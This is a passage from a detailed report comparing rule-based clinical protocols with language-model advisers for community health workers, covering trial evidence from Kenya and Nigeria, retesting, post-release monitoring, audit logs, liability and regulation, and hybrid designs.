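Software can give the advice its designers intended without helping patients. Local physicians helped write the Cambodian protocol's recommendations, yet antibiotic prescribing barely changed. A language model whose replies pass every review could fail in the same way. Showing that a tool helps requires comparing patients treated with and without it, and the comparison must be very large to detect an effect on the most serious outcomes.

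Agweyu and colleagues designed their Kenyan trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% of patients to 1%. After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH hired two outside academics to work out how much bigger the trial would have to be to test for a reduction in serious adverse events as well. Their simulations, based on the trial's early results, suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial had fewer than 10,000, and the researchers decided not to extend it.

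The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives a similar answer. In the group without the tool, 17 of 4,654 patients (0.37%) died or went into hospital. For an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from that level, even if researchers could assign patients individually, a trial would need roughly these numbers:

| True reduction in deaths and admissions | Patients in each group | Patients in total |
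|---|---|---|
| One half | 13,000 | 26,000 |
| One quarter | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| One tenth | 406,000 | 813,000 |

A trial's information about an event comes mainly from the patients who have it, so an outcome that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many patients. Effect size matters even more, because detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many. A tool that prevents a quarter of deaths and admissions would be a great success, but showing that would still take 120,000 patients.

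The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in about 12 weeks. At that pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would take nearly two and a half years, and by then the clinics would probably want a newer model. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, since performance depends on the model version. A trial of a fixed protocol needs just as many patients, but the developers can keep the rules unchanged during the trial, and a ministry can then install the same rules the researchers tested.

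Few funders will pay for trials of this size, so researchers often judge the health worker's decisions, usually from written records, instead of the patient's recovery. A study in Nigeria tested the effect of having the judge examine the patient as well.

### Two examinations of the same patient

Abaluck and colleagues studied 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, run by EHA Clinics, between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker, who took a history, examined the patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker wrote a second version. Nobody acted on either plan. A physician then did a fresh consultation and treated the patient. That evening or the next day, the physician rated the worker's two plans without being told which one came after the model's advice.

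Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The team chose its four main outcomes beforehand in a study plan, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2025). The outcomes were whether the treatment contained any error, whether it contained a severe error, which treatment plan was better, and whether the treatment matched the test results.

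In response to the advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. After 95% of consultations, they said the model had helped them give better care.

The physicians saw little difference between the assisted and unassisted plans. Because of a software error, they always read the unassisted plan first until late February, so their ratings cover only the patients seen after the team fixed it, about 450 in all. They found an error in 64% of the unassisted plans and about 63% of the assisted ones. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer to 2 points more, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one like the 7-point fall in treatment errors that Penda's first study found. The share of plans with the most severe potential harm, about 3% of the total, fell by about 1 point,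 a borderline result. None of the other three main outcomes improved significantly.

The plans did improve in some details. The share missing medicines fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, and the share missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points, from 41%. But the workers also ordered more tests that the physicians thought useless, about 10 per 100 patients instead of 8.

Three academic physicians in Kano were more favourable. Two of them used the written notes to review each of 59 patients' cases, also without knowing which plan was which.

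| The same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change in errors after the model's advice | 16 points fewer | 4 points fewer, not significant |
| Change in plans with a risk of long-term harm | 8 points fewer | 6.5 points fewer, not significant |
| Unassisted plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Assisted plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

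The researchers picked these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the two plans. These patients are not typical, so it is unknown whether the academics would have preferred the assisted plans for everyone else. The physicians' figures are also imprecise because there were so few patients, so the two groups may not have disagreed much about long-term harm, though they clearly disagreed about which plan was better overall.

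### What the laboratory found

The test results provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. After the model's advice, workers ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, only one of which would have been positive. This avoided unnecessary testing in the dry season, when fewer than 3% of patients had malaria. In the one positive case, the model had advised the worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

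For the other two conditions, the advice led to more tests, but few of them were positive. One of the 27 extra anaemia tests was positive (4%), although the team's own screening found anaemia in 11% of eligible adults. One of the 15 extra urine tests was positive (7%), slightly above the 4% found by screening. At 50 cents each, the urine tests may have been worth doing. Treatment for the three conditions was wrong in about 7% of the cases the team could check, and the advice made no significant difference.

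These results also cast some doubt on the physicians as a standard. Their own plans included a test for only 4 of the 49 patients with anaemia and 9 of the 15 with malaria. The health workers, who tested far more freely, had ordered a test for 13 of those 15 before they saw any advice. So a plan that differs from the physician's is not always worse, and the physicians may have marked down some good ideas because they hadn't thought of them.

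Hostility to AI probably doesn't explain the ratings. The physicians' guesses about which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, and they tended to rate a plan higher if they believed the model had contributed to it.

### Why the advice made so little difference

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, despite an instruction to be brief. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions and found that 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the rest would not clearly have done either.

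Such mixed advice could still help if workers kept the good parts. They followed about a third of it overall. The study's figures work out to 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken them further away. Workers did best with general advice to patients and worst with laboratory tests, where most of the changes they accepted took them further from the physician's plan. Designers of these tools often rely on health workers to catch the model's mistakes, but that safeguard hardly worked in this study.

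Sparse notes were only a small part of the problem. The researchers took the physician's account of each patient's symptoms and signs, attached it to the worker's plan, and ran the model again. Its suggestions on tests and prescriptions improved slightly, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's.

The study has limits. The workers knew that someone was watching and that their plans would never reach a patient. Most of the patients were adults, and the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician, so many of the cases the model advised on were outside the workers' usual job. A study of children with coughs and fevers might have different results.

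### What this means for testing by record review

The academic reviewers had the physician's note and every test result, which is more than Penda's raters had, so they may not have been misled by better writing. A manual check suggested that much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics gave the assisted plans a lot of credit for dealing with it, more than the on-site physicians did.

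Either side could be right, and neither a two-week trial nor a score on a written note could settle which. High blood pressure does damage over years, and the academics had more training in such risks. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore joint would start taking tablets every day. The clinic's prompt had also told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority, so the reviewers praised some advice that the clinic had asked the model to hold back.

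Record review is still useful for catching mistakes that are visible in the note, such as a wrong dose or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and it is cheap enough to repeat. It is much weaker as evidence that care has improved. Before a tool spreads to many clinics, its developers should have a second clinician independently examine at least a few hundred patients, using laboratory tests where good ones exist. Fixed protocols need this check too, because a reviewer reading ePOCT+ records from Tanzania would have found the required fields filled in, and only the observers in the room knew how often nobody had counted the child's breaths.

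### What to repeat after a change

No tool stays as its developers first tested it. The amount of retesting depends on what has changed:

| Change | Fixed protocol | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| New guideline | Edit the rules, run every case again and compare with the old results | Edit the prompt and review a new sample, including unrelated complaints |
| New district | Check local drugs, tests and diseases, then pilot | The same, plus a new sample in the local language |
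| New model version | Nothing | Review a full new sample; examine patients again if workers respond differently |

The advantage of rules is clearest when a guideline changes. Suppose WHO raised the fast-breathing cutoff for children over one year from 40 to 45 breaths per minute. The developers could run all 600,000 or so cough cases through the old and new versions and list every difference. There should be exactly 240, one for each combination of 48 ages and five breathing rates in children with no danger sign and no chest indrawing. If there were 241, something else would have changed by mistake. The ministry would still have to approve the new rule and retrain staff, which would probably cost more than the programming.

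Someone can make the same edit to a language model's prompt in a minute, but nobody can list its effects. In one case from the Kenyan record review, the model's reply reflected the wording of the prompt more than the patient's needs. A new line about breathing rates could likewise influence replies about patients who have no cough, so the new sample has to include complaints that the edit wasn't meant to affect.

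Both kinds of tool are harder to judge in a new district. A fixed protocol's rules will run as before, but they may no longer suit the patients. *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol* requires adapting and retesting the rules for each country, but that may not be enough, since similar protocols performed so differently in Tanzania and Cambodia. A ministry should at least run a pilot that measures prescribing and recovery.

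Moving a language model to a new place also changes its rate of harmful advice. Suppose a model gives harmful advice for 2% of malaria patients and 0.05% of everyone else. Where malaria accounts for 1% of visits, the overall rate is 0.07%, and 3,000 reviews would probably find two or three cases at most. Where malaria accounts for 30% of visits, the rate is 0.6%, nine times higher, with the same model and prompt. Language adds to the uncertainty, because models scored lower in languages other than English, both in the tests PATH cites and in those of Rutunda and colleagues.

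A language model tool can have its model replaced, a change that fixed protocols never face. Korom and colleagues present Penda's ability to swap any model into AI Consult as a strength, and technically it is, but evidence from one model doesn't carry over so easily to another. OpenAI says that Penda's first study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The model listed for the later trial was released in May 2025, but the trial enrolled its first patients in April, so the model may have changed partway through. Abaluck and colleagues don't name the model that advised the Nigerian workers, so we can't tell which products their results apply to.

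Newer models are usually better on average, and Agweyu and colleagues expect the same here. The 3,000 reviews are meant to catch new mistakes in rare cases, which a model can make even if its average improves. Generating the replies would cost about $120 at Penda's 4 cents a patient. Having a senior doctor read each one would cost about $27,500 at the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda and colleagues paid, or twice that with two readers.

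Developers can reduce the work of retesting by running the old and new models on the same notes and asking doctors to read only the replies that differ in substance. They should add fresh notes each time, because a prompt tuned on the old cases will look better than it is. Repeating a patient trial for every new version isn't realistic, but it makes more sense when a change alters what health workers do, as when Penda replaced a button with automatic alerts.

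### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only in a busy clinic. Penda's teams had tested the automatic version of AI Consult extensively before launch, but replies slowed down once many clinicians were using it at once. Penda found this out by sitting with clinicians as they worked. Some clinicians were also writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so good advice arrived too late to use.

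Penda's managers could see the clinician's notes, the model's reply and the final record for each of more than 8,000 model calls a day. Their main measure was the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. This share is easy to track, but it can be high because clinicians didn't see the alerts, didn't read them or had good reason to reject them. Someone has to review individual cases to find out which. Penda could also safely test a new version on real notes by logging its alerts without showing them to clinicians, as it did for the comparison group in its first study.

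Regular review by doctors is still necessary, but it detects problems slowly. Suppose harmful replies doubled from 4% to 8% after an update. Detecting the change would take about 550 reviews before the update and 550 after, based on the formula for comparing proportions. A team that reads 50 a week would need 11 weeks for the second set. In that time Penda would see about 77,000 patients, and roughly 3,000 of them would get harmful advice because of the update. Automatic counts can detect a change much faster. If the share of visits with a red alert jumped from 35% to 40%, Penda could detect it within two days. The jump wouldn't show whether the advice had become better or worse, but doctors could use it to decide when to start reading.

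Waiting for staff to report problems is not enough. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports in nearly 40,000 visits. In Nigeria, workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of consultations, perhaps because the form required them to explain any error they reported. Yet when they left the study, 56% of the workers said the model had made errors.

A fixed protocol needs less of this because its rules can't drift, but the conditions it is used in can change. Bacteria may become resistant, a clinic may run out of CRP tests, and workers may start to skip the app or overrule it. Managers therefore need to track antibiotic prescribing, unfinished consultations and referrals, and to check periodically that patients recover as well as they did in the trial.

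For language models, Agweyu and colleagues recommend lifelong monitoring of the kind drug companies do for new medicines. They doubt that developers will do this unless a regulator requires it, and Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the managers of a fixed protocol can reinstall the previous rules. A clinic that rents its model from a company can't go back to the old version if the company has withdrawn it. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own server can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes.

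## Scope limits, audit trails and responsibility

Developers can test a tool only on the kinds of patients they think to include, but clinics also see other kinds. A team that has tested its software thoroughly on coughs may never have tried it on a burn. Health workers need to know which patients a tool covers and what to do for those it doesn't.

### Where a fixed protocol stops

A fixed protocol's limits are written into its program. The first is usually age. The e-POCT that Keitel and colleagues tested was for feverish children aged 2 to 59 months, so it offered no guidance for a six-year-old. The list of complaints is another limit, since a worker can't select one that isn't there. If a child has a danger sign, the protocol ends by recommending a hospital and doesn't need to distinguish meningitis from severe malaria.

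IMCI already covers a child whose symptoms look like both malaria and pneumonia. Last Mile Health, a non-profit that supports community health workers in Africa, opens its case for AI with such a child. Under IMCI, the worker does a malaria test, counts the child's breaths and treats whichever illness the findings support, or both. IeDA, the tool that Terre des hommes developed for Burkina Faso, lists all the classifications that fit a child, with the treatment for each.

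Illnesses that the protocol omits cause more trouble. *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* (Bessat, Zonon and D'Acremont, 2019) reports interviews with 21 health workers who used IeDA, all of whom said it omitted common problems such as burns, wounds, skin disease and urinary infections. For a fever with no clear cause, IeDA's advice was as vague as the IMCI booklet's. Some summaries gave health workers little more to tell a mother than "Fever: no malaria".

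IeDA ended with a free-text field for extra diagnoses and treatments. In about half of the interviews and group discussions, workers admitted that they sometimes added an antibiotic the tool had not recommended. Some did this for a fever with no known cause, where the rules gave no guidance, and others for an ordinary cough, which the rules covered. A wider scope would therefore have prevented only some of these prescriptions.

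A protocol can also refer too many patients. IMCI requires hospital referral for any infant under two months with a temperature of 37.5°C or more, but some of the workers thought they could have managed a few of these infants themselves.

### The price of a wider scope

ePOCT+ covers children from the first day of life, in some countries up to the age of 15, and it is not limited to fever. Tan and colleagues hoped that the wider age range would spare workers from switching tools between one child and the next.

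Each condition added to a protocol needs questions, a rule that combines the answers, a treatment, doses by age and weight, and criteria for referral. It may also need a test. In some countries ePOCT+ includes urine, glucose, dengue and typhoid tests, according to the comparison by Beynon and colleagues. A national panel must then review the new branch, and the developers must check that it hasn't changed any of the old ones. Evidence also becomes scarcer as conditions are added. Tan and colleagues found little on conditions specific to children over five.

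Patients can also have several conditions at once, so someone should check that the treatments are compatible. A protocol with *n* diagnoses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 190 for 20 diagnoses and 2,415 for 70. A computer can list them all, and most will be harmless, but clinicians have to judge the doubtful ones.

The extra work for the health worker is smaller, because the app asks many questions only when they are relevant. In Rwanda, for example, it asks for breathing rate, heart rate and blood oxygen only if the child has a respiratory complaint. Questions that ask for an overall impression of the child also save time, because each replaces several separate signs, but those signs are then missing from the record.

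### Drawing a limit around a language model

A language model has no built-in list of the patients or complaints it covers, so developers have to add those limits from outside the model. Without them, it will usually respond to a question about a burn, a difficult birth or a sick animal, whether or not anyone has tested it on such cases.

The simplest way to limit a chatbot's scope is to name the subject and the user's role in the prompt. Developers can also choose the material the model works from. PATH describes SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot for Indian community health workers who care for pregnant women. Its developers trained it on guidelines for conditions such as anaemia, high blood pressure and gestational diabetes. Clinicians in India rated the accuracy of its English answers highly, but accuracy on questions about pregnancy is little evidence of how the chatbot would respond if a worker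 asked about a feverish toddler.

There is little direct evidence on how well such limits hold in frontline clinics. In the Nigerian study, the model did not reliably follow its instructions to be brief and to treat high blood pressure as a low priority. Newer models probably follow instructions more closely. A developer can measure how well the limits hold by sending the model out-of-scope questions and counting how many it fails to refuse. Even 300 correct refusals in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 100, by the 3/*n* bound.

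A list of allowed outputs is a firmer limit, because an ordinary program can reject any diagnosis or drug that isn't on it. But it guarantees only that the answer is on the list. If the list has 30 conditions and the patient has a different one, the model will choose a wrong condition unless the list also includes "none of these, refer", and it may choose a wrong one even then. The list also doesn't restrict any free text that accompanies the choice.

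Another approach is to limit who uses the model. In Ethiopia, Last Mile Health and the health ministry built HEP Assist, a call centre where community health workers describe difficult cases to clinical supervisors. The supervisors consult an AI tool that Last Mile Health says was trained only on ministry protocols. By March 2026, more than 650 workers had used the service for over 6,700 consultations. Last Mile Health reports a 90% resolution rate, meaning that workers got the guidance they asked for, though it was not necessarily right. The next step is to give the tool directly to at least 1,800 workers. That would be quicker than a phone call, but it would remove the supervisor, who is best placed to notice advice that goes beyond the protocol or the worker's skills.

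Limits on an official tool don't apply to the other chatbots on a worker's phone. In a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, cited by Last Mile Health, 80% already used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received no training in these tools or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the advice. Respondents may be better connected than most community health workers. Still, if a ministry makes its own tool very narrow, some workers will probably ask an unrestricted one about everything else.

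### Advice the worker can't carry out

Medically correct advice can still be wrong for the health worker who receives it if acting on it falls outside their scope of practice. In its 2019 recommendations on digital health, WHO supported decision tools on mobile devices for health workers, but only for tasks already within that scope.

If the 18-month-old with the cough did inhale a groundnut, a hospital doctor might order an X-ray and then remove the nut with a scope. A community health worker can do neither, and reading a page about X-ray findings would only delay the journey. The useful advice is to send the child at once to a hospital that can do both, and to explain what to watch for on the way.

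The developers of a fixed protocol account for which drugs and tests are available when they write the rules. Tan and colleagues, for example, added substitute drugs after field testing showed that clinics sometimes ran out of the recommended ones. A language model needs the same information in its prompt. The Nigerian prompt listed the clinic's seven tests, but such a list is wrong when one runs out, unless someone updates it or the software checks the clinic's stock records. Even with a current list, the model may suggest a test that isn't on it.

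### Reconstructing the advice after a death

Suppose instead that the child went home without amoxicillin and died of pneumonia two days later. An investigator would want to know what the worker entered, what the tool advised and why.

| What the investigator needs | Fixed protocol | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the child | The answer to each question | The exact note, including earlier drafts |
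| Instructions in force that day | Version of the rules | Prompt, model version and settings such as temperature |
| Advice | Classification and treatment, which a rerun will reproduce | The saved reply, which a rerun may not reproduce |
| Reason for the advice | The branch that the answers led to | The model's explanation, which may not be the real cause |
| What happened next | Whether the worker accepted the advice | Whether the advice appeared on screen, and the final plan |

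The investigator can repeat the calculation using the rules and the worker's answers. If the worker entered 38 breaths a minute, the program classified the illness as a cold because 38 is below 40. If the investigator changes the entry to 44, the program recommends amoxicillin, which shows how much the recommendation depended on the count.

Rerunning a language model gives weaker evidence of what the worker was told than rerunning a fixed protocol, because the new reply can differ from the one the worker read. The company may also have withdrawn that version of the model. The clinic therefore has to save each reply when the model produces it. With AI Consult, one visit can generate five or more replies, because the software sends the record to the model after each part of the visit. The investigator needs all of them in order.

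The log should also record what appeared on the screen. When the infant in Penda's first study died, the pop-ups were unreliable, so someone reading a log of the alerts alone could wrongly conclude that the clinician had ignored them.

Fixed protocols don't always leave good records either. IeDA tablets send their data to a server at least once a week, so if a tablet breaks, several days of consultation records could be lost. In South Africa, the printout from an electronic version of IMCI was meant to be the child's clinical record. Nurses interviewed for *Challenges of using e-health technologies to support clinical care in rural Africa* complained that the printout often lacked classifications, which they had to fill in by hand.

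It also matters whether the worker accepted what the tool proposed. According to Swiss TPH, the Basel institute that helped develop ePOCT+, health workers rejected 35% of the tool's diagnoses of uncomplicated severe malnutrition in Tanzania and 70% in Rwanda. A reviewer who saw only the tool's proposals would wrongly assume that many of these children had received treatment for malnutrition.

### Why a model's stated reason may not be the cause

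In a fixed protocol, comparing a breathing rate of 38 with the threshold of 40 both determines the advice and explains it. A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, by choosing likely next tokens. It is therefore likely to mention the breathing rate when it advises against an antibiotic, whether or not the rate led to that advice.

In a hypothetical version of the note about the child, the worker ends with "looks like a cold, no antibiotic planned", and the model agrees, giving the normal breathing rate as its reason. To test whether the worker's opinion influenced the model, an investigator could run the note a hundred times with that line and a hundred times without it. If the model advised against the antibiotic in 95 runs with the line and 60 without it, the opinion had a large effect, even though it was missing from the model's explanation. These numbers are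 invented, but clinicians' opinions do influence models' advice in this way.

Models that reason at length before answering are only a partial exception. The written reasoning can affect the answer, because the model generates each token from the earlier ones, but it can also omit something that influenced the answer. An investigator can still use the explanation as evidence of what the worker read and may have relied on. To study what caused the answer, the investigator needs to rerun the model with altered notes, which is possible only if someone has kept the model.

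### Answers entered without looking

The log of a fixed protocol can mislead in a different way, because it contains whatever the worker typed. In *Identifying clinical skill gaps of healthcare workers*, Karoui, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2025) searched the records of 20,085 ePOCT+ consultations at 16 Rwandan health centres for suspicious patterns, such as one value appearing far too often. Breathing rate was the worst affected, with suspicious patterns at nine centres. The researchers then observed 188 consultations at the ten centres with the most irregular data. Workers there did not measure breathing rate in 43% of the cases where the app asked for it, most often because they thought the child didn't need it.

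The app let workers mark a breathing rate as "not feasible", but some seem to have entered a number without measuring, possibly to avoid explaining themselves at the next monitoring visit. Karoui and colleagues warn that making it harder to skip a measurement could produce more false values.

Many other entries were honest mistakes. Observers judged 70% of weights to be poorly measured, usually because the child was wearing heavy clothes. At most centres, registration desk staff, often without clinical training, took such measurements and wrote them on paper for the nurse to type in later. The app's warnings about implausible values therefore reached the nurse, not the person who had measured the child. An investigator who relied on the log might blame the nurse for someone else's mistake.

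Mandatory questions with no "unknown" option encourage health workers to guess. In the South African study, some nurses admitted making up answers when, for instance, a grandmother had brought the child and didn't know the date of birth. Most nurses also opened the program only after they had examined the child, so the order of entries in the log didn't match the order of the examination.

More worryingly, workers may enter false findings to get the drug they want. None of the studies of frontline protocols measured this directly. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* provides the closest evidence. In it, a physician described making up data because the system would otherwise block a prescription. The researchers did not see this happen, and the physician wanted to get past a pop-up, not to change the program's advice. Frontline workers do falsify data for other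 reasons. Estifanos, Gezahegn and colleagues (2022) interviewed Ethiopian health staff about intentional false reporting in maternal and newborn care. Their title, *The false reporter will get a praise*, comes from a complaint that honest reporters are discouraged.

The design of ePOCT+ may make this kind of cheating easier but less necessary. During field tests, clinicians selected signs that led to a severe diagnosis and a referral they disagreed with. The developers responded by highlighting those signs in the app. The highlighting helps workers take the question seriously, but it also shows them which answer to avoid. But workers who disagree can reject the diagnosis or add a drug, as many did in the Rwandan trial. An open override leaves a much more useful record than a false breathing rate, so a ministry that wants accurate data should probably keep overrides easy.

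In a protocol that uses the IMCI cutoffs, developers could check whether workers choose breathing rates to qualify children for amoxicillin. They could compare entries for children aged 11 months, who need 50 breaths a minute to qualify, with entries for children aged 13 months, who need only 40. True breathing rates should be almost the same at both ages, so if entries of 40 to 43 were much more common at 13 months, some workers would probably be choosing the number to get the drug. A cluster of entries at exactly 40 would prove little, since a worker who counts for 15 seconds and multiplies by four will often get 40.

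Workers can manipulate a language model too, by rewording the note until the advice suits them or by leaving out an awkward finding. This is harder to detect than manipulation of a fixed protocol, because an auditor has no blank fields or cutoffs to check. The auditor could detect rewording from saved drafts, but would have no record of a finding the worker never wrote down.

### Who answers for an error

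Responsibility for an error depends partly on where it began. If a nurse entered a breathing rate of 38 without counting, the nurse is at fault, though a clinic that gives one person a hundred patients in a morning shares the blame. If the count was right but the rule was bad, the people who wrote and approved the rule are responsible. If the app departed from the approved rule, the developer is responsible.

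Fixed protocols make these cases fairly easy to tell apart. Under *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol*, health ministries approve the algorithms before anyone programs them, so an investigator can find out who accepted a given cutoff. Tan goes further and argues that Tanzania's ministry should take over ownership of ePOCT+. The ministry would be responsible for updating the rules as well as approving them.

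A language model involves more parties than a fixed protocol. One company trains the model, another organisation may write the prompt, a clinic decides to use the model, and a worker accepts the reply. Any of them may have contributed to a harmful sentence, and none approved that sentence before the worker read it. A ministry can approve the prompt and the test results, but that is a much looser approval than approving a rule.

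Both kinds of tool leave the final decision to the health worker. Tan and colleagues give shared responsibility as one reason for asking workers for their overall impression of a child. Leaving the decision to workers respects their judgement, but it also protects developers. It is fair to blame a worker for accepting bad advice only if they had a realistic chance of recognising it. A nurse using a fixed protocol can check that 44 is more than 40. The Nigerian workers followed the model's unhelpful suggestions almost as often as its helpful ones, so it would be unreasonable to make workers like them the main safeguard against a model's errors. The organisation that chose the model, wrote the prompt and saw the test results is better placed to prevent harm and should carry more of the responsibility.

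### How regulators treat rules and models

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with other kinds of medical information, and it must support or advise a healthcare professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

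The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance, dated January 6, replaces a 2022 version, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Under the 2022 version, only software that offered a list of options could qualify. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports criticism that this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to a single answer. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The guidance doesn't define "clinically appropriate", but a protocol that recommends amoxicillin because the national guideline names it as the only first choice would seem to fit.

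*FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), a trade commentary from the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, explains that the FDA tests rules engines and generative models the same way, by asking whether a clinician can independently assess the basis for the advice. Written rules should pass more easily because the app can display the finding and the cutoff behind its advice. A language model can cite a guideline for the clinician to check, which may satisfy the FDA even if the model didn't base its reply on that guideline. The test is also meant for users with enough training to do this checking. A community health worker with a few weeks of training may not be the kind of professional Congress had in mind, and the FDA's device policies still cover software meant for patients and caregivers.

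The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software which uses a patient's data to detect unsafe drugs or excessive doses is a medical device. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into a class that an outside body must assess before sale, whether the software uses fixed rules or a language model. Some developers have assumed that European law is less strict. Tan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neither the FDA nor the EU's device coordination group regarded tools like theirs as medical devices, and that the law therefore did not require the tests they ran.

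The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats fixed protocols and language models differently. Its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so it should not cover a protocol like ePOCT+. A language model counts as high-risk if it is in a medical device that needs outside assessment. Its developer must manage risks, provide for human oversight and make the system log events automatically, and its users must keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short if a family complains a year after a death. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 and, separately, no longer applying most of them directly to medical devices.

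Compensation comes under a different law, a new EU directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable for harm from defects. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. If the technology is so complex that a patient would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume one. That could help someone harmed by a language model more than someone harmed by a written rule, which is easier to inspect. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, and the software behind ePOCT+ is open source.

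WHO's guidance has no legal force, but it is more directly relevant to ministries in poorer countries. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, a category that includes current language models, recommends that developers design them for well-defined tasks. It also recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for health care, and require independent audits after any large-scale release. For fixed protocols, the SMART Guidelines set out how to document the rules but not who is liable when a rule is wrong.

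American and European law doesn't govern a public clinic in Rwanda or Tanzania, and Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. A ministry or clinic network can still put many of the same protections into its contract with the developer. The contract could specify who approves changes to the rules, the prompt or the model, how long the developer must keep the logs and old versions, and who compensates the family if the tool's advice contributed to a death.

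## Combined designs and the guarantees they keep

People can check a fixed protocol's advice beforehand and trace it afterwards, but health workers can only answer the questions it contains. They can enter any note into a language model, though nobody can list its replies in advance. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* proposes combining the two, with a language model as the interface and "structured, guideline-derived logic" behind it, in workflows that each country has tested locally. Brey and colleagues expect this to make tools easier to use without losing accountability, but their short comment does not describe such a tool or cite a trial of one.

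They also set five tests for any AI tool in primary care:

1. It helps at the clinician's hardest moment. A rural nurse may see more than 70 patients a day, and a prediction that leads to no action only adds work.
2. It helps clinics keep track of patients who move, miss follow-up or have records scattered across several places.
3. The evidence comes from ordinary clinics, with safety results broken down by geography, language and gender.
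4. People can understand, review and correct its decisions, and the worker can override them.
5. It protects health workers instead of shifting the blame for errors onto them.

Failing any one of these should slow a rollout. Most of them concern how a ministry introduces a tool, so a fixed protocol or a language model on its own could also pass or fail them. The fourth depends most on the design, and it conflicts with the first because people can review a decision only if someone has recorded the findings behind it, which takes time.

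### Four ways to combine a model with rules

A fixed protocol guarantees four things: the same input always gives the same output, clinicians can review the advice in advance, the outputs come from a closed list, and an investigator can trace the path from findings to advice. How many of these guarantees a combined design keeps depends on what the language model does in it.

In one design, the model extracts findings and a rule engine decides. The worker writes a note about the 18-month-old with a cough, and the model fills in a form: breathing rate 44, convulsions no, chest indrawing no. The engine compares 44 with the cutoff of 40 and returns a classification of pneumonia and a treatment, amoxicillin. All four guarantees hold from the form onwards. None of them covers the step from note to form, since the model may fill in the form differently on another day or if the note is worded differently.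 But if the clinic saves both the note and the form, an investigator can compare them.

A simpler design puts the rules in the model's prompt. Clinicians can review the rules, but the model may not follow them, as happened with the Nigerian prompt's instruction on blood pressure. The model may also cite a rule that had no influence on its answer. Penda's AI Consult partly uses this design. According to a summary from Acquire Frontline, Penda embeds guidelines for malaria, HIV and childhood illness in the tool.

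Developers can also let the model give open-ended advice and add a short program that checks for danger signs and, if it finds one, replaces the advice with an urgent referral. The program should only add referrals, never cancel one that the model recommends. This protects against the worst mistake, failing to refer a child with a danger sign, but the model still decides about amoxicillin unchecked when a child has no danger signs. The protection also depends on how the danger signs reach the program. If the worker ticks six boxes, the model's advice can't affect the check, but if the model extracts the signs from a note and misses a convulsion, the program will miss it too. There seems to be no published test of this design with frontline health workers.

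Finally, a model can draft the rules before any patient arrives. Clinicians correct and approve them, and the clinic runs only the approved version. Because that version is a fixed protocol, it keeps all four guarantees. It also keeps the drawbacks, including having nowhere to record the grandmother's remark about groundnuts. This design saves time for the developers but not for the health worker.

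| Design | Same input, same output | Review in advance | Bounded outputs | Traceable path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model extracts, rule engine decides | From the extracted findings onwards | Rules, but not extraction | Yes | Yes, if the clinic saves the note and the findings |
| Rules in the prompt | No | Rules, but not replies | Only with a separate check | No |
| Danger-sign check overrides the model | Only when the check finds a danger sign | Only the check | Only the referral | Only when the check finds a danger sign |
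| Model drafts, clinicians approve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Emergency messages to nurses in India

Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families to care for mothers and newborns, runs a WhatsApp service in India where its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month. The nurses' most urgent task is to spot emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to help them do this.

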